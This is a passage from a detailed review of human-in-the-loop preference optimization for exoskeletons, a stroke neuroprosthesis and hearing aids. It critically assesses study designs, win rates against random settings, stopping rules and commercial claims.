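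Six volunteers who had never worn an exoskeleton tested the method on step length, duration, width and height and on two angles of pelvis movement. After an hour of setup, each walked with 30 gaits in about an hour. They decided when to start and stop each walk and could repeat a gait before answering. The team then switched to a final test without telling them. Each person compared the gait LineCoSpar had picked for them with four random ones. Four people preferred LineCoSpar's choice all four times, one preferred it three times, and one preferred it once.

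Participants preferred the chosen gait in 20 of 24 comparisons, or 83%. Someone answering at random would have a 1 in 16 chance of favoring it all four times, so four perfect scores among six people are good evidence that the search usually works. The person who preferred it only once in four comparisons may have ended up with a poor gait or answered unreliably, and four comparisons are too few to tell which.

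### Mapping the whole range

A search for a favorite gathers most of its evidence near that favorite, so it reveals little about what people dislike or which parameters matter to them elsewhere in the range. The third method, *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020), was therefore designed to map the wearer's utilities across the whole range while avoiding gaits that feel unsafe. The study used four parameters, with 1,750 possible gaits.

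After each walk, the wearer rated the gait as very bad, bad, neutral or good, and could also compare it with the previous one. "Very bad" meant the gait felt so unsafe or uncomfortable that the wearer never wanted to repeat it. A rating on this four-category scale gives up to two bits of information, while a comparison gives at most one. Ratings also mark the boundary of the region to avoid, which comparisons alone cannot do because the better of two gaits may still be frightening. ROIAL skips gaits that the model predicts the wearer would find very bad. It then picks the gait, from a random sample of the rest, whose answers should most reduce the model's uncertainty. This favors questions that the wearer can answer easily but whose answers the model cannot yet predict, because a close call for the wearer yields almost no information.

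Three able-bodied people each walked with 30 gaits, less than 2% of the total, and then with ten new ones whose ratings the model had predicted. Most predictions were within one category of the wearer's rating. This is easy to achieve, because always guessing "neutral" would be within one category of every rating except "very bad", and the team deliberately left gaits they expected to be very bad out of the test. Li and colleagues list the high noise in the ratings as a limitation.

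The maps show that all three people strongly disliked gaits with the smallest pelvis angles but disagreed about step length and duration, a pattern that a list of favorites would not reveal. If a larger study confirmed this, designers could remove those pelvis angles for everyone and leave each wearer to tune only the steps. Step duration and sideways pelvis movement mattered most to the two more experienced wearers, while the forward tilt of the pelvis mattered most to the newcomer. With only three people, though, any other difference between them could be the cause.

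### Starting from what earlier wearers liked

The Atalante searches started afresh with each person. Lee and colleagues (2023), in *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons*, instead started with data from an earlier study in which people tuned an ankle exoskeleton on a touchscreen grid. They trained a neural network on those people's preferences to rank patterns of assistance by how much a wearer would probably like them. This *pretraining* on other users' data gives the search a useful starting point before the new wearer has compared any settings.

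The new wearers tuned four parameters: the peak torque, its timing, and how the push built up and died away. An evolutionary algorithm generated variations on patterns that the earlier wearers had liked, and the network ranked them. The wearer compared the highest-ranked variation with their previous choice and had to pick one. Each choice led to a new batch of variations and a new ranking. According to the University of Michigan, wearers made up to 50 choices with no time limit, and most were repeatedly choosing the same pattern by the 45th.

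Wearers then compared their final pattern with randomly generated but plausible patterns and chose their own 88% of the time on average. The published dataset covers 13 people, who each did the experiment three times, but the university reports 14 participants.

Pretraining should help most with preferences that people share and less where they differ, and it may at first pull an unusual wearer toward what the others liked. The earlier wearers had also adjusted only peak torque and timing, so their choices can't have provided much evidence about how the push should build up and die away. Fewer than 50 questions is manageable, but it is not obviously fewer than a search without pretraining needs. In one version of their method, Taddei and colleagues tuned four prosthesis parameters from scratch with 15 starting comparisons and then about 35 more per run. The machines and stopping rules differ,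 so this comparison can't show whether the earlier data reduced the number of questions.

### Random alternatives are easy to beat

Most of these studies judged success by asking wearers to compare the final setting with random ones.

| Search | Parameters | People | Answers per search | Wins against random settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineCoSpar | 6 | 6 | up to 29 comparisons and 30 suggestions | 83% |
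| Lee and colleagues | 4 | 13 or 14 | up to 50 comparisons | 88% |
| Taddei and colleagues, five levels per parameter | 4 | 3 | about 15 comparisons | 93% |
| Taddei and colleagues, continuous range | 4 | 1 | about 50 comparisons, 15 of them shared by three runs | 67% |

A win rate near 90% does not by itself show how close a setting is to the best one, because it also depends on how accurately the wearer answers. If a wearer prefers a setting to 90% of the alternatives and answers without error, it will win 90% of its comparisons with random ones. Among 10,000 possible settings, that still leaves about 1,000 the wearer would like more. But if the wearer's answers were right only 90% of the time, even the best setting would win only about 90% of its comparisons.

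Random settings also tend to be a weak baseline because one badly chosen parameter can spoil an otherwise comfortable walk, and a bad choice is more likely when there are more parameters. A wearer could therefore prefer the tuned setting every time even if a sensible default would have suited them just as well.

*Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator*, a series of case studies, describes one participant who ranked each setting as better or worse than the one before, while an algorithm combined the rankings to choose the next batch. The participant then compared the final setting with a generic one and with the search's starting point, and liked the starting point best. This is only one person, but comparing the final setting with random ones could have missed the problem, because both it and the starting point may have been better than most random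 settings.

Neither the Atalante experiments nor the prosthesis experiment compared the tuned settings with the default, which would show whether tuning was worth the effort, or with settings chosen by other wearers, which would show whether each wearer needed their own. Taddei and colleagues did measure how evenly one amputee walked. The difference between the two legs in swing time fell from 13.4% with the person's own prosthesis to 7.6% with the tuned powered one, and the difference in the time each foot spent on the ground fell from 6.2% to 3.9%. But the comparison changed both the prosthesis and the settings, so the powered knee might have produced the improvement without tuning.

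### Keeping the options far enough apart

Taddei and colleagues' participants struggled toward the end of a run, when the search offered pairs that felt alike. Arens and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-based assistance optimization for lifting and lowering with a soft back exosuit*, addressed this by building the just-noticeable difference into the search. Their exosuit has two parameters, which set how strongly it helps the wearer's back when lifting a load and when lowering one.

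They first measured the thresholds in separate experiments. People tried two levels of one parameter, with the other held constant, and said which was stronger. The main search then used these thresholds when choosing pairs. Like the other searches, it had to balance promising settings against uncertain ones, so it scored each setting by its estimated utility plus an allowance for uncertainty. Each block of the experiment had 12 comparisons.

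By a rough calculation, an answer gives about 0.19 bits of information when two settings differ by the usual 75% threshold. If the difference is halved, the 75% falls to about 63% on the Bradley–Terry curve and an answer gives only 0.05 bits, so the search would need between three and four times as many questions to learn the same amount. This calculation assumes that preference works like perception, which is optimistic because a person may clearly feel that one setting pulls harder and still not care which they get. The threshold is therefore a minimum distance, and useful pairs may have to be further apart.

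Each person's preferred settings were consistent and differed from other people's, but overall, wearers wanted more help with lifting than with lowering. A default with that imbalance would presumably suit many of them better than equal help with both. Preferences also depended on body measurements, but in the ankle studies, height and weight did not predict what people chose. Lifting may depend more on body size than walking does.

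Measuring thresholds takes time, but a team can do it once and reuse the results for later wearers. Medrano and colleagues list earlier studies that measured thresholds for settings on other devices, including the stiffness of prosthetic ankles. Taddei and colleagues assumed their 10% threshold without measuring it, and they recommend using measured thresholds to choose pairs of settings in future work.

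### When to stop asking

CoSpar and LineCoSpar used the simplest stopping rule, a fixed number of questions. This makes the session predictable, but it keeps some people walking after the search has settled and stops others too soon. Taddei and colleagues tried two rules that depend on the person's answers.

The first version allowed five levels per parameter. In each comparison, the wearer tried the current favorite against a setting drawn from a random line or from those already tried. The search stopped once the favorite had won three comparisons in a row, or after 15 comparisons. A wearer who answered by tossing a coin would produce three such wins in a row within 15 comparisons about two-thirds of the time, so an early stop is weak evidence that the search has found anything. The chosen settings later won about 25 of 27 comparisons against random settings, which is much stronger evidence.

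The second version allowed any value within each parameter's range. It stopped when the model's estimate of the best setting stayed within 10% of the same point for five comparisons in a row, or after 40 comparisons. Only one person used it, a 59-year-old who had lost a leg above the knee. The three runs took about 35 comparisons and 14 minutes each, after nearly seven minutes of initial comparisons.

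Estimates that were stable within a run differed between runs. The preferred stiffness while the knee was bending was 1.0, 1.8 and 0.6 newton-meters per degree in the three runs, covering most of the permitted range of 0.4 to 1.8. The start of the bend varied between 43% and 60% of the stride. Some of this variation may not matter to the wearer, since the knee reached similar maximum angles with all three settings. The chosen settings lost to random ones in three comparisons, and in two of those the knee bent almost equally far with both. The wearer may have been choosing between settings that felt much the same, in which case the 67% win rate understates how well the search worked, but nine comparisons with one person cannot establish that.

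Repeating the search exposes this kind of instability but requires many more comparisons. A quicker check would be to finish with a few comparisons between the proposed setting and clearly different ones with nearly the same score from the model. If the wearer had no consistent preference among them, the search could stop and select whichever was safest or used the least energy.

Asking for comparisons did not clearly save time over tuning by hand. People using the thumbstick took 10.9 minutes on average to set four timings on a hip exoskeleton. The prosthesis search, counting the starting comparisons, took 8.5 minutes with five levels per parameter and about 20 with a continuous range. These times are only roughly comparable because the tasks differed. The better reasons to use an algorithm are that it can try combinations a person would not think of and that the wearer does not have to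 learn any controls.

### Fatigue, mostly assumed

Designers of these methods often justify asking fewer questions by citing the effort each one takes. Neither the three Atalante experiments nor the prosthesis experiment measured fatigue. Li and colleagues limited their ratings to four categories because they assumed that more would burden wearers and make the answers less reliable. Arens and colleagues cite the high mental and physical effort of tasks such as lifting as a reason for their approach, but their published data, like those of Lee and colleagues, contain people's answers and no ratings of tiredness.

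Taddei and colleagues come closest to evidence of fatigue. They capped their first version at 15 comparisons to avoid it, and later suspected it when the estimate kept changing during the 59-year-old's third run. By the start of that run, the person had made about 85 comparisons in 34 minutes of testing. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but boredom or a preference that changed with practice would produce the same pattern. Repeating a comparison between two clearly different settings early and late in the session, and asking for a tiredness rating each time, would help distinguish these explanations. A tired person would tend to answer inconsistently late in the session, while someone whose preference had changed would consistently give the new answer.

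The missing measurements matter most for the people these exoskeletons are meant to help. The Atalante volunteers were all able-bodied and evidently managed an hour of walking and answering questions. Tucker and colleagues expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences, and these users may also manage fewer walks in a session.

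## A walking aid after stroke: preferred settings and beneficial settings

A healthy volunteer who picks a poor exoskeleton setting wastes some energy, but someone who walks with difficulty after a stroke may practice a worse gait. In *Balancing Biomechanics and Preference in Assistive Device Tuning via Metric-Regularized Optimization*, Choe, Chappell and colleagues (2026) measured which settings stroke survivors preferred and how each setting changed their walking. Nine people took part, typically about nine years after a stroke that had weakened one side of the body. They used a stimulator that the group had introduced in *A Propulsion Neuroprosthesis Improves Overground Walking in Community-Dwelling Individuals After Stroke* (2024). Its electrodes make the shin muscle lift the toes and the calf muscle push the foot off the ground.

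The team kept the shin stimulation constant for safety and varied the onset and strength of the calf stimulation. Onset ranged from 10% to 80% of the way through the weaker foot's time on the ground, and strength went up to the most the person could tolerate. Five levels of each made 25 settings. Participants walked on a treadmill for five six-minute bouts, alternating 30 seconds without stimulation and 30 seconds with it. They compared each setting with the previous one and said which felt safer, which was more comfortable and which helped them more. The team ordered the settings so that consecutive ones felt clearly different.

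Cameras and force plates recorded the gait. To account for practice and tiredness, the team compared each stimulated period with the unstimulated one just before it. Thirty-six clinicians later watched videos of successive settings side by side and answered the same three questions. Many judged more than one patient, which produced 96 sets of preferences. The team discarded sets that showed a bias, such as always favoring the first option, including the answers about assistance from two of the nine patients.

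### What each goal costs the other

Choe and colleagues fitted one Gaussian process to each person's preferences and another to each of 20 standard gait measures. To compare preference with a gait measure, they found the setting with the best predicted score on one and looked up its predicted score on the other. The table gives median changes relative to walking without stimulation.

| Gait measure | Best setting for that measure | Patients' preferred setting | Clinicians' preferred setting |
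|---|---|---|---|
| Forward push against the ground (N·s/kg, higher is better) | +0.068 | −0.030 | 0.000 |
| Time on the ground divided by time in the air (higher is better) | +0.201 | +0.031 | +0.057 |
| Angle of foot to floor on landing (radians, lower is better) | −0.132 | +0.032 | +0.060 |

The typical patient's preferred setting therefore gave a weaker push than no stimulation. Optimizing gait alone led to settings that patients and clinicians liked slightly less than one picked at random. On a scale where 0 is a person's average liking for the settings and 1 is their favorite, the best settings for these three measures had median scores between −0.11 and −0.32 among patients and between −0.05 and −0.21 among clinicians.

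Part of the gap in the table is unavoidable, because the setting with the strongest predicted push must beat every other setting on predicted push. The peak of a curve fitted to noisy half-minute measurements also tends to be too high. The comparisons with no stimulation and with a random setting are more informative, and they suggest liking and push are closer to unrelated than opposed. If they were unrelated, the setting with the strongest push would score about zero for liking on average, and the medians are not far below that. But even then, a patient's preference would be a poor guide to which setting helps.

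Preference is sometimes a better guide. Clites and colleagues saw a symmetrical gait when people walked at their preferred ankle stiffness, although that stiffness had no significant link with energy use. Whether a preferred setting is also beneficial depends on the device and the benefit in question.

### What patients and clinicians judge by

To find out what the preferences depended on, Choe and colleagues broke the recordings of each joint angle, force and position into 96 main patterns of variation. They then approximated each person's preferences with a weighted sum of these gait features, adding one at a time the feature that most improved the fit. Three or four features were enough for a correlation above 0.8. The chosen features differed greatly from person to person, so a designer could not replace everyone's judgments with the same few measurements.

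The close fit is weaker evidence than it seems that people care about the selected features. Each person's preferences form a smooth surface over two parameters, and a simple surface with one peak has only five adjustable coefficients besides its overall height. A procedure that can choose among 96 features, each also a smooth surface, will often match it with a few of them, whether or not the person cares about those features. Running the same procedure on invented preferences would show how much of the fit comes from having so many features to choose from.

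When a setting looked safe to clinicians, it usually looked comfortable and helpful to them too. Pelvic movement was important in approximating all three judgments. Among patients, the knee seemed to matter more for safety and the ankle for assistance, but the sample was too small to confirm this. The clinicians judged from video what the patients could feel, without the conversation the two would have in a clinic.

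Shepherd and Rouse (2020) measured this kind of disagreement directly in *Comparing preference of ankle–foot stiffness in below-knee amputees and prosthetists*. Seven people with a below-knee amputation walked on a prosthetic ankle without knowing its stiffness, while prosthetists watched. After each walk, everyone privately indicated whether they wanted the ankle stiffer or softer. On average, the prosthetists preferred an ankle 26% stiffer than the walkers did, a difference of more than two stiffness steps in the range of one common commercial foot.

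The patients were also much more consistent. When the ankle was about 6% stiffer than they liked, they asked for a softer one 84% of the time, whereas the prosthetists were that reliable only when it was about 23% too stiff. When a patient and a prosthetist chose a stiffness together, the result did not consistently favor either of them. One patient with very consistent preferences moved toward the prosthetist's choice, saying the prosthetist might know what was best in the long term. That may have been sensible, because a person can consistently prefer something harmful. Shepherd and Rouse had no independent measure of which stiffness was right, so they could not say whose preference was better.

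### Preference with a penalty for worse gait

Choe and colleagues' remedy is to choose the setting the patient likes best among those that do not make the chosen gait measures worse. They implement it as a penalty. For a setting a, the score to maximize is

score(a) = P(a) + α × Σⱼ (|wⱼ| / σⱼ) × min(Mⱼ(a), 0)

P(a) is the person's modeled preference, and Mⱼ(a) is the change in gait measure j compared with walking without stimulation, with improvements counted as positive. Only negative changes affect the score. Dividing by σⱼ, the measure's usual variation during unstimulated walking, puts different measures on a common scale. The weight wⱼ reflects how much the measure contributed to approximating this person's preferences, and α sets the overall strength of the penalty.

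Suppose a patient's favorite setting has a preference score of 1 but worsens a measure of weight 0.5 by 0.4σ. With α at about 3.2, the value Choe and colleagues used for their main results, the penalty is 3.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.64, which lowers the favorite's score to 0.36. A setting that has a preference score of 0.8 and worsens no measure would then rank higher. But if the favorite worsened the measure by only 0.1σ, its score would be 0.84 and it would still rank first. The penalty therefore permits small losses, and a larger α makes it more like a strict limit.

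The choice of measures is a weakness. For each patient, the team protected the measures that best approximated the patient's preferences, which may not be the ones that matter most for recovery. If a patient's preferences hardly depended on push-off, it could get worse without penalty. A therapist could correct this by choosing different measures to protect.

The next table shows the results for patients' judgments of assistance. On the gait scale, 0 means no change from unstimulated walking and 1 is the best value for that measure. Where a goal pursued alone scores exactly 1, it does so by definition.

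| Measures considered | Setting chosen for | Median preference | Gait outcome, lower quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Gait alone | −0.40 | 1 |
| One | Preference alone | 1 | −0.62 |
| One | Preference with penalty | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Ten | Gait alone | −0.12 | 1 |
| Ten | Preference alone | 1 | −0.43 |
| Ten | Preference with penalty | 0.55 | −0.01 |

When the penalty covered one measure, at least half the patients could avoid it with almost no loss in preference, because a setting they liked just as much did no harm. With ten measures, the median preference fell to about halfway between an average setting and the favorite, and about a quarter of the gait outcomes were still slightly negative. Ten measures are harder to satisfy because improving some makes others worse, and each added measure shrinks the range of acceptable settings.

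For one patient, the team balanced perceived assistance against three measures. The preferred setting worsened all three by 4.5% to 15.8%, while the balanced setting improved them by 6.8% to 11.4%. The worst setting reduced knee-straightening torque by 53%, so careless tuning could do harm.

All these results come from offline models, and nobody walked with the balanced settings. The models that selected the settings also scored them, which may make the method look better than it is. A fair test would bring the patients back to walk with their preferred, gait-optimal and balanced settings without knowing which was which. It should also include walking without stimulation, because the patients never compared any setting with having the device off.

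Janwani, Lerner and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton*, tested their predictions on people walking. Three volunteers tried 24 settings of a hip exoskeleton, for three minutes each, while the team measured energy use and asked for comfort ratings. Their algorithm looks for every setting whose comfort cannot improve without increasing energy use. It sets no penalty and leaves the choice among these settings open. In 17 of 18 comparisons from new five-minute walks, the models correctly predicted which of two such settings was more comfortable or used less energy.

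One volunteer was most comfortable with the exoskeleton switched off but used the least energy when it helped the hip bend with nearly its full force. The only volunteer with previous experience of the device found strong assistance both comfortable and efficient. Practice may reduce the conflict between comfort and efficiency, though three people are too few to establish that. The sessions lasted three to four hours, which many people recovering from a stroke could not manage.

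### Benefits that wearers cannot feel

Elliott Rouse, who led several of the ankle studies at Michigan, thinks engineers pay too much attention to energy use. Rouse told the University of Michigan that "we're developing exoskeletons to do something that people can't actually perceive." On this view, people will adopt a device only if they notice what it does for them, so designers should aim for benefits wearers can feel.

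The perception experiment by Medrano, Rouse and colleagues supports the premise for most people. Individual thresholds for noticing a change in energy use ranged from 6.4% to 69.9% and averaged about 23%. Exoskeletons of the previous decade had saved 9.6% on average, a change the average wearer would judge correctly only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Three of the ten participants had thresholds below 9.6% and could probably feel the saving. Recent savings can be similarly small, as with the knee exoskeleton in *A Single-Source Dual-Drive Flexible Knee Assistive Exoskeleton for Elderly Daily Locomotion* (2026), which saved between 4.3% and 12.0%, depending on the terrain.

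People are much better at sensing some settings. In *Amputee perception of prosthetic ankle stiffness during locomotion*, eight prosthesis users reliably noticed a 7.7% change in stiffness. The energy threshold is uncertain because it is based on about a third of the usual 300 answers per person. Someone who wears an exoskeleton all day might also notice feeling less tired by evening.

In a later experiment, *The economic value of augmentative exoskeletons and their assistance*, Medrano, Thomas and colleagues (2023) measured how much wearers valued the help by having them bid in auctions for the payment they would accept to keep walking uphill. The assistance alone was worth about 34% of the price of walking without an exoskeleton, but wearing the unpowered device reduced the value by about 32%, so the net value was close to zero. Wearers evidently noticed both the help and the burden, and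 measuring energy use would not show how they weighed the two.

This supports Rouse's case for devices that help healthy people, where the wearer partly decides what the device is for. But according to the auction study itself, rehabilitation devices have the clearer goal of restoring impaired walking. Choe and colleagues also protected gait measures and did not measure energy use, so the argument against energy use does not count directly against their method.

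A benefit can matter even if the wearer cannot feel it, and preferences alone will not protect it. In *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator*, two people with amputations tuned a powered ankle by telling the researchers what they wanted. With the settings they chose, they used 14% and 6% more energy than with a generic setting, and both increases are below the average threshold for feeling a difference. One of them found the chosen setting comfortable at first but said it "didn't feel good later." A constraint can guard against losses like these and still let the wearer choose among the remaining settings.

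### Why two parameters make the constraint easy

There were only 25 settings, so Choe and colleagues could measure all of them in under 13 minutes of stimulated walking. A clinician can see from the grid which settings worsen a given measure and exclude them. Testing four parameters with ten levels each would take 83 hours at the same pace, so a model would have to predict most of the outcomes, although the team could still test the few settings it recommended.

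Checking is harder when the whole policy can change. In *Recursive Self-Improvement of Exoskeleton Assistance Policies through Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote the control program for an elbow exoskeleton and revised it using one wearer's comments and muscle activity. The wearer liked one revision more even though both measured muscles worked harder than before. The team could easily cap the motors' torque and its rate of change whatever the program did, but those caps did not ensure useful help in situations new to the program. When the wearer dropped a bag of water, the motors kept assisting, and all four muscles measured in that trial worked harder than in a normal one. The stroke experiment also covered only one situation, slow walking on a treadmill, but repeating its whole grid at another speed would take only half an hour of walking.

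## Hearing aids tuned by A/B listening comparisons

In 2018 Widex, a Danish manufacturer, began selling hearing aids that people tune by comparing two sounds through a phone app, wherever they are. Thousands of people have done this on their own, whereas exoskeleton wearers compared settings under an engineer's supervision.

Tuning a hearing aid means adjusting the gain, or amplification, in several frequency bands. In a clinic, an audiologist starts from a prescription and then changes the gains in response to the patient's complaints. Nielsen (2015) points out in *Systems for Personalization of Hearing Instruments* that the patient has to put a sound into words, and the audiologist has to turn those words into gains. "Tinny" could mean too much treble or too little bass. Some first-time users never complain, because they assume the professional knows how an aid should sound.

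Patients also tend to judge a change by the audiologist's voice, and they may not hear the change at all. Whitmer and colleagues report that the median listener, hearing short sentences, only just noticed an extra 4 decibels (dB) in a broad low or middle frequency band and 7 dB in a high one. (Ten decibels more sounds about twice as loud.) Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer (2019) tested 41 listeners with octave-wide bands in *Discrimination of Gain Increments in Speech* and measured typical thresholds of 6.3 to 9.6 dB. Listeners needed changes of 4 to 12 dB to show consistent preferences, depending on the band and the direction of the change. A patient who approves of a 2 dB change may therefore just be pleased that the audiologist made an adjustment.

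Listeners can say which of two sounds is better without having to describe either one, but audiologists rarely ask them to because it takes so long. *Preferred Strength of Noise Reduction for Normally Hearing and Hearing-Impaired Listeners* cites a survey of 251 audiologists in which 58% set noise reduction using the manufacturer's default and 38% used their own expertise.

### From a thesis to a phone app

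Nielsen's doctoral project, funded by Widex and the Danish science ministry, aimed to reduce the number of comparisons needed. The listener switches between sounds A and B and moves a slider between "A is much better" and "B is much better". A Gaussian process then updates its estimate of the person's preferences, and the algorithm picks the next pair based on how much it might improve on the best setting found so far. A listener who can reliably use five slider positions provides up to 2.3 bits of information per answer, compared with one bit for a simple choice between A and B.

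In Nielsen's experiments, listeners reached a setting they significantly preferred within 10 to 20 rounds when tuning up to four parameters. *The Collaboration between Hearing Aid Users and Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Sound* (Balling, Mølgaard and colleagues, 2021) describes the development tests, in which ten people tuned the sound of music. Eight preferred the result to the original setting in blind comparisons. For the other two, the search never converged on a setting. All four authors work for Widex or its parent group, WS Audiology.

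Widex named the commercial version SoundSense Learn. It adjusts the gain in three overlapping bands (bass, middle and treble), each with 13 levels, which gives 2,197 possible settings. The gain can fall by up to 12 dB in every band. It can rise by up to 12 dB in the bass but only 6 dB in the other two, because more gain there could make the aid whistle. Widex at first capped the search at 20 comparisons.

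In *SoundSense Learn*, Martin and Townend (2018) contrast those 20 steps with the more than two million comparisons needed to test every pair. This overstates the algorithm's advantage, since no sensible search tests every pair. Identifying one setting in 2,197 takes 11.1 bits, or 12 error-free choices. The levels are also only 1 or 2 dB apart, a difference most people can't hear in speech. By Whitmer and colleagues' thresholds, the range holds roughly seven distinguishable levels of bass, five of the middle band and three of treble. That makes about 100 settings, or just under seven bits. Thirteen well-chosen questions could supply that much information even if one answer in ten were wrong, so a limit of 20 is plausible for listeners who answer consistently.

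### A blind test with 20 listeners

*Perceptual Effects of Adjusting Hearing-Aid Gain by Means of a Machine-Learning Approach* (Jensen, Hau and colleagues, 2019) tested the commercial version. Widex funded the study and employed three of the five authors, and the other two worked at the Danish laboratory that ran it. Twenty experienced hearing-aid users, aged 72 on average, tuned the aids for 12 recorded scenes. They aimed for better sound quality in four pieces of music, more comfort in four noisy places and clearer speech in four scenes with people talking. Every search ran for the full 20 comparisons.

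The hearing aids sat on a dummy head and the listeners heard the output through headphones, so the team could record each scene with each setting. On a second visit, listeners rated the recordings from 0 to 100, and neither they nor the experimenter knew which setting was playing.

| What listeners rated | Prescribed setting | Self-tuned setting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound quality, four pieces of music | 60.0 | 66.5 | +6.5 |
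| Comfort, four noisy places | 45.2 | 49.6 | +4.4 (not significant) |
| Comfort, traffic noise only | 43.8 | 54.1 | +10.3 |
| Clarity, four scenes with speech | 48.6 | 49.5 | +0.9 (not significant) |

Tuning improved comfort in the music and traffic noise scenes. The other three comfort scenes contained a babble of voices, and some participants said they felt impolite listening in on private conversations, which may have distracted them from judging comfort. Tuning hardly changed clarity. The prescription already aims to make speech intelligible, and raising or lowering three broad frequency bands leaves little room to improve on it.

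An earlier in-house Widex test with a similar design had more favorable results. According to Martin and Townend, 84% of participants preferred their own settings to the prescribed one, and 89% preferred them for music quality. Comfort rose by almost 20 points. Jensen and colleagues suggest that the instructions explain some of the difference. The earlier test defined comfort more as tolerating a scene for a long time, which may have encouraged people to turn the sound down.

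For music, the hearing aid's automatic features improved quality ratings more than tuning did. With automatic sound classification switched off, the noise reduction treated music as noise, and listeners rated the quality at 32.6. Switching classification on raised the rating to 60.0, about four times the gain that tuning then added. This comparison somewhat understates the effect of tuning, which started from a good setting, but owners of the real product start from that setting too.

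Two of the 20 listeners rated their own settings below the prescribed one on all three qualities, in some cases by a wide margin. The other 18 gained on at least one quality, but 17 or 18 would have done so by chance if each person had been equally likely to gain or lose on each quality. Six people gained on all three, compared with the two or three expected by chance.

The chosen gains covered almost the entire permitted range, and people who made similar changes didn't benefit by similar amounts. Jensen and colleagues conclude that preferences are highly individual, but an unreliable search would also scatter the results. For the six people who benefited on everything, the gain each person chose for a given band varied by an average of 9.6 dB across the four scenes with the same goal. Either the right setting depends heavily on the scene, or the search ends in a different place each time.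 The listeners tuned each scene only once, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

They also added about 5 dB of bass on average. A prescription with more bass might have provided part of the benefit without any tuning, but the study did not test one. The participants did not hear their own voices through the aids. If they had, they would probably have wanted less bass.

One advantage of comparisons over sliders may be that the final settings depend less on the starting point, a concern when people tuned a hip exoskeleton with a thumbstick. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners moved the gain controls themselves and ended at settings that depended strongly on where they began. In another experiment, which used an older comparison-based search, changing the starting point affected only how long the search took. Nobody had yet tested the effect of the starting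 point in SoundSense Learn.

### How owners use the feature

About 20% of people with access to SoundSense Learn used it, according to Widex's article in Hearing Review (2019). In November 2018, Martin and Townend had put regular users at about 10%, counting people who saved a setting and used it again at least a week later. Widex describes the change as a substantial rise, but the later figure may be based on a looser definition of use.

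A sample of about 13,000 users had saved more than 33,000 settings, though around half had saved only one. Users had applied more than half of the saved settings at least five times, so for many owners the tuning was more than a novelty. The figures leave out people who tuned the sound without saving it and people who gave up halfway, so they can't be used to calculate a completion rate.

Widex also surveyed 118 people who had tried its aids for several weeks. Of the 53 who had used the feature, 38 said it had improved a listening situation and 42 said they would recommend it. Their answers may be biased, because they knew which setting was their own and had worked through 20 comparisons to get it. Widex takes the low rate of use as a sign that the automatic settings satisfy most people, but some owners may not know about the feature or may not want to answer the questions.

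### Fifteen presets and 420 answers per person

In *Personalizing over-the-counter hearing aids using pairwise comparisons* (2022), Vyas, Brummet and colleagues at the University of Iowa took on the harder problem of fitting hearing aids that people buy without an audiologist. They described each fitting by 24 numbers, which give the sound level reaching the eardrum at eight frequencies for each of three input levels. They computed prescriptions for 934 hearing tests from a national health survey and grouped similar ones. At a normal speech level, fifteen presets, each the average of one group, were enough to come within 5 dB of the prescription for 95% of Americans with mild to moderate hearing loss.

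The reduction works because most people's prescriptions occupy a small part of the 24-dimensional space. But the presets cover what a formula would prescribe, and people may want something else. Many listeners in Widex's blind test moved at least one band by more than 5 dB.

Thirty-five people then compared each of the 105 pairs of presets four times. From each person's 420 answers, the team could estimate that person's true favorites, simulate any search and check whether the search found one of them. Widex could not run this check because it did not know which of the 2,197 settings a listener would have liked best.

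People answered consistently for some pairs and changed their minds on others, probably because some presets sounded alike to them. Most had one favorite preset or a few. For some people, no preset beat all the others, and their choices did not form a consistent ranking. The Bradley–Terry rule requires such a ranking, so a single hidden score may describe these listeners badly. But with only four answers per pair, chance alone would produce some apparent contradictions.

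*Evaluation of Hearing Aid Personalization Algorithms* (Jensen, Vyas and colleagues, 2022; a different Jensen) simulated five search algorithms using answers from 28 older adults, apparently from an earlier stage of the same data collection. After 5 to 15 comparisons, all five were inaccurate and gave different results from one run to the next. The best one tracks how often each preset has won and how often the listener has heard it. After 20 comparisons, its choice was on average within 5 dB of the listener's favorite at every frequency, and it ended on one of the listener's top three presets in 70% of simulations, compared with 20% for picking at random.

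Jensen, Vyas and colleagues judged this too slow for real use in a 2022 follow-up with 32 listeners, *Improving Hearing Aid Personalization Algorithm Efficiency with User Preference Correlations*. They looked for presets that the same people tended to like or dislike together, since an answer about one is also evidence about the other. They estimated that this could reduce the 105 pairs to 72, but they had not yet tested the shortcut on new listeners. The National Science Foundation and a federal institute for disability research funded both projects.

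### Why Widex and Iowa reach different conclusions

The two groups disagree less about the numbers than their conclusions suggest. Widex allowed 20 comparisons, and Iowa's best early algorithm did reasonably well with 20. But Widex tested whether the tuned setting was better than the prescribed one, while Iowa tested whether the search had found the listener's favorite setting. If a listener would prefer a third of all settings to the prescribed one, a search can find an improvement within a few comparisons and still be far from the favorite. So Widex's remark in Hearing Review that users often reach a better sound after a few comparisons is compatible with Iowa's poor results with 5 to 15 comparisons.

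The algorithms also differed. Iowa's first five treated the presets as unrelated, so even a listener who never made a mistake would have to answer 14 questions to identify the preferred preset with certainty. Results after 5 or 10 questions were bound to be poor. Widex's Gaussian process also uses each answer to estimate preferences for similar settings, and listeners indicate how strongly they prefer one setting over the other.

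When Vyas and colleagues built similarity into a later algorithm, it found the best preset in a median of 25 comparisons, half as many as the best existing method needed. They concluded that people could configure over-the-counter aids this way without professional help. The median also comes from simulation, and a simulated listener never gets bored or forgets what sound A was like, so real people may need more comparisons.

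If the search goes wrong, a Widex owner can return to a setting that a professional fitted, but a buyer of an over-the-counter aid may have no good setting to return to. Twenty comparisons seem adequate for improving a decent fitting, but it is less certain that they can replace one. Widex has a commercial interest in the more favorable interpretation, although its blind test results included the people who did worse.

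### Tuning each frequency band separately

Ni, Lobarinas and Kehtarnavaz (2024), in *Efficient Personalization of Amplification in Hearing Aids via Multiband Bayesian Machine Learning*, reduced the number of comparisons by assuming that a listener's preference in one frequency band does not depend on the others. Their aids had five bands with eight levels each, for a total of 32,768 settings. The group's previous method allowed only three levels per band, or 243 settings, and still took about 200 comparisons and an hour.

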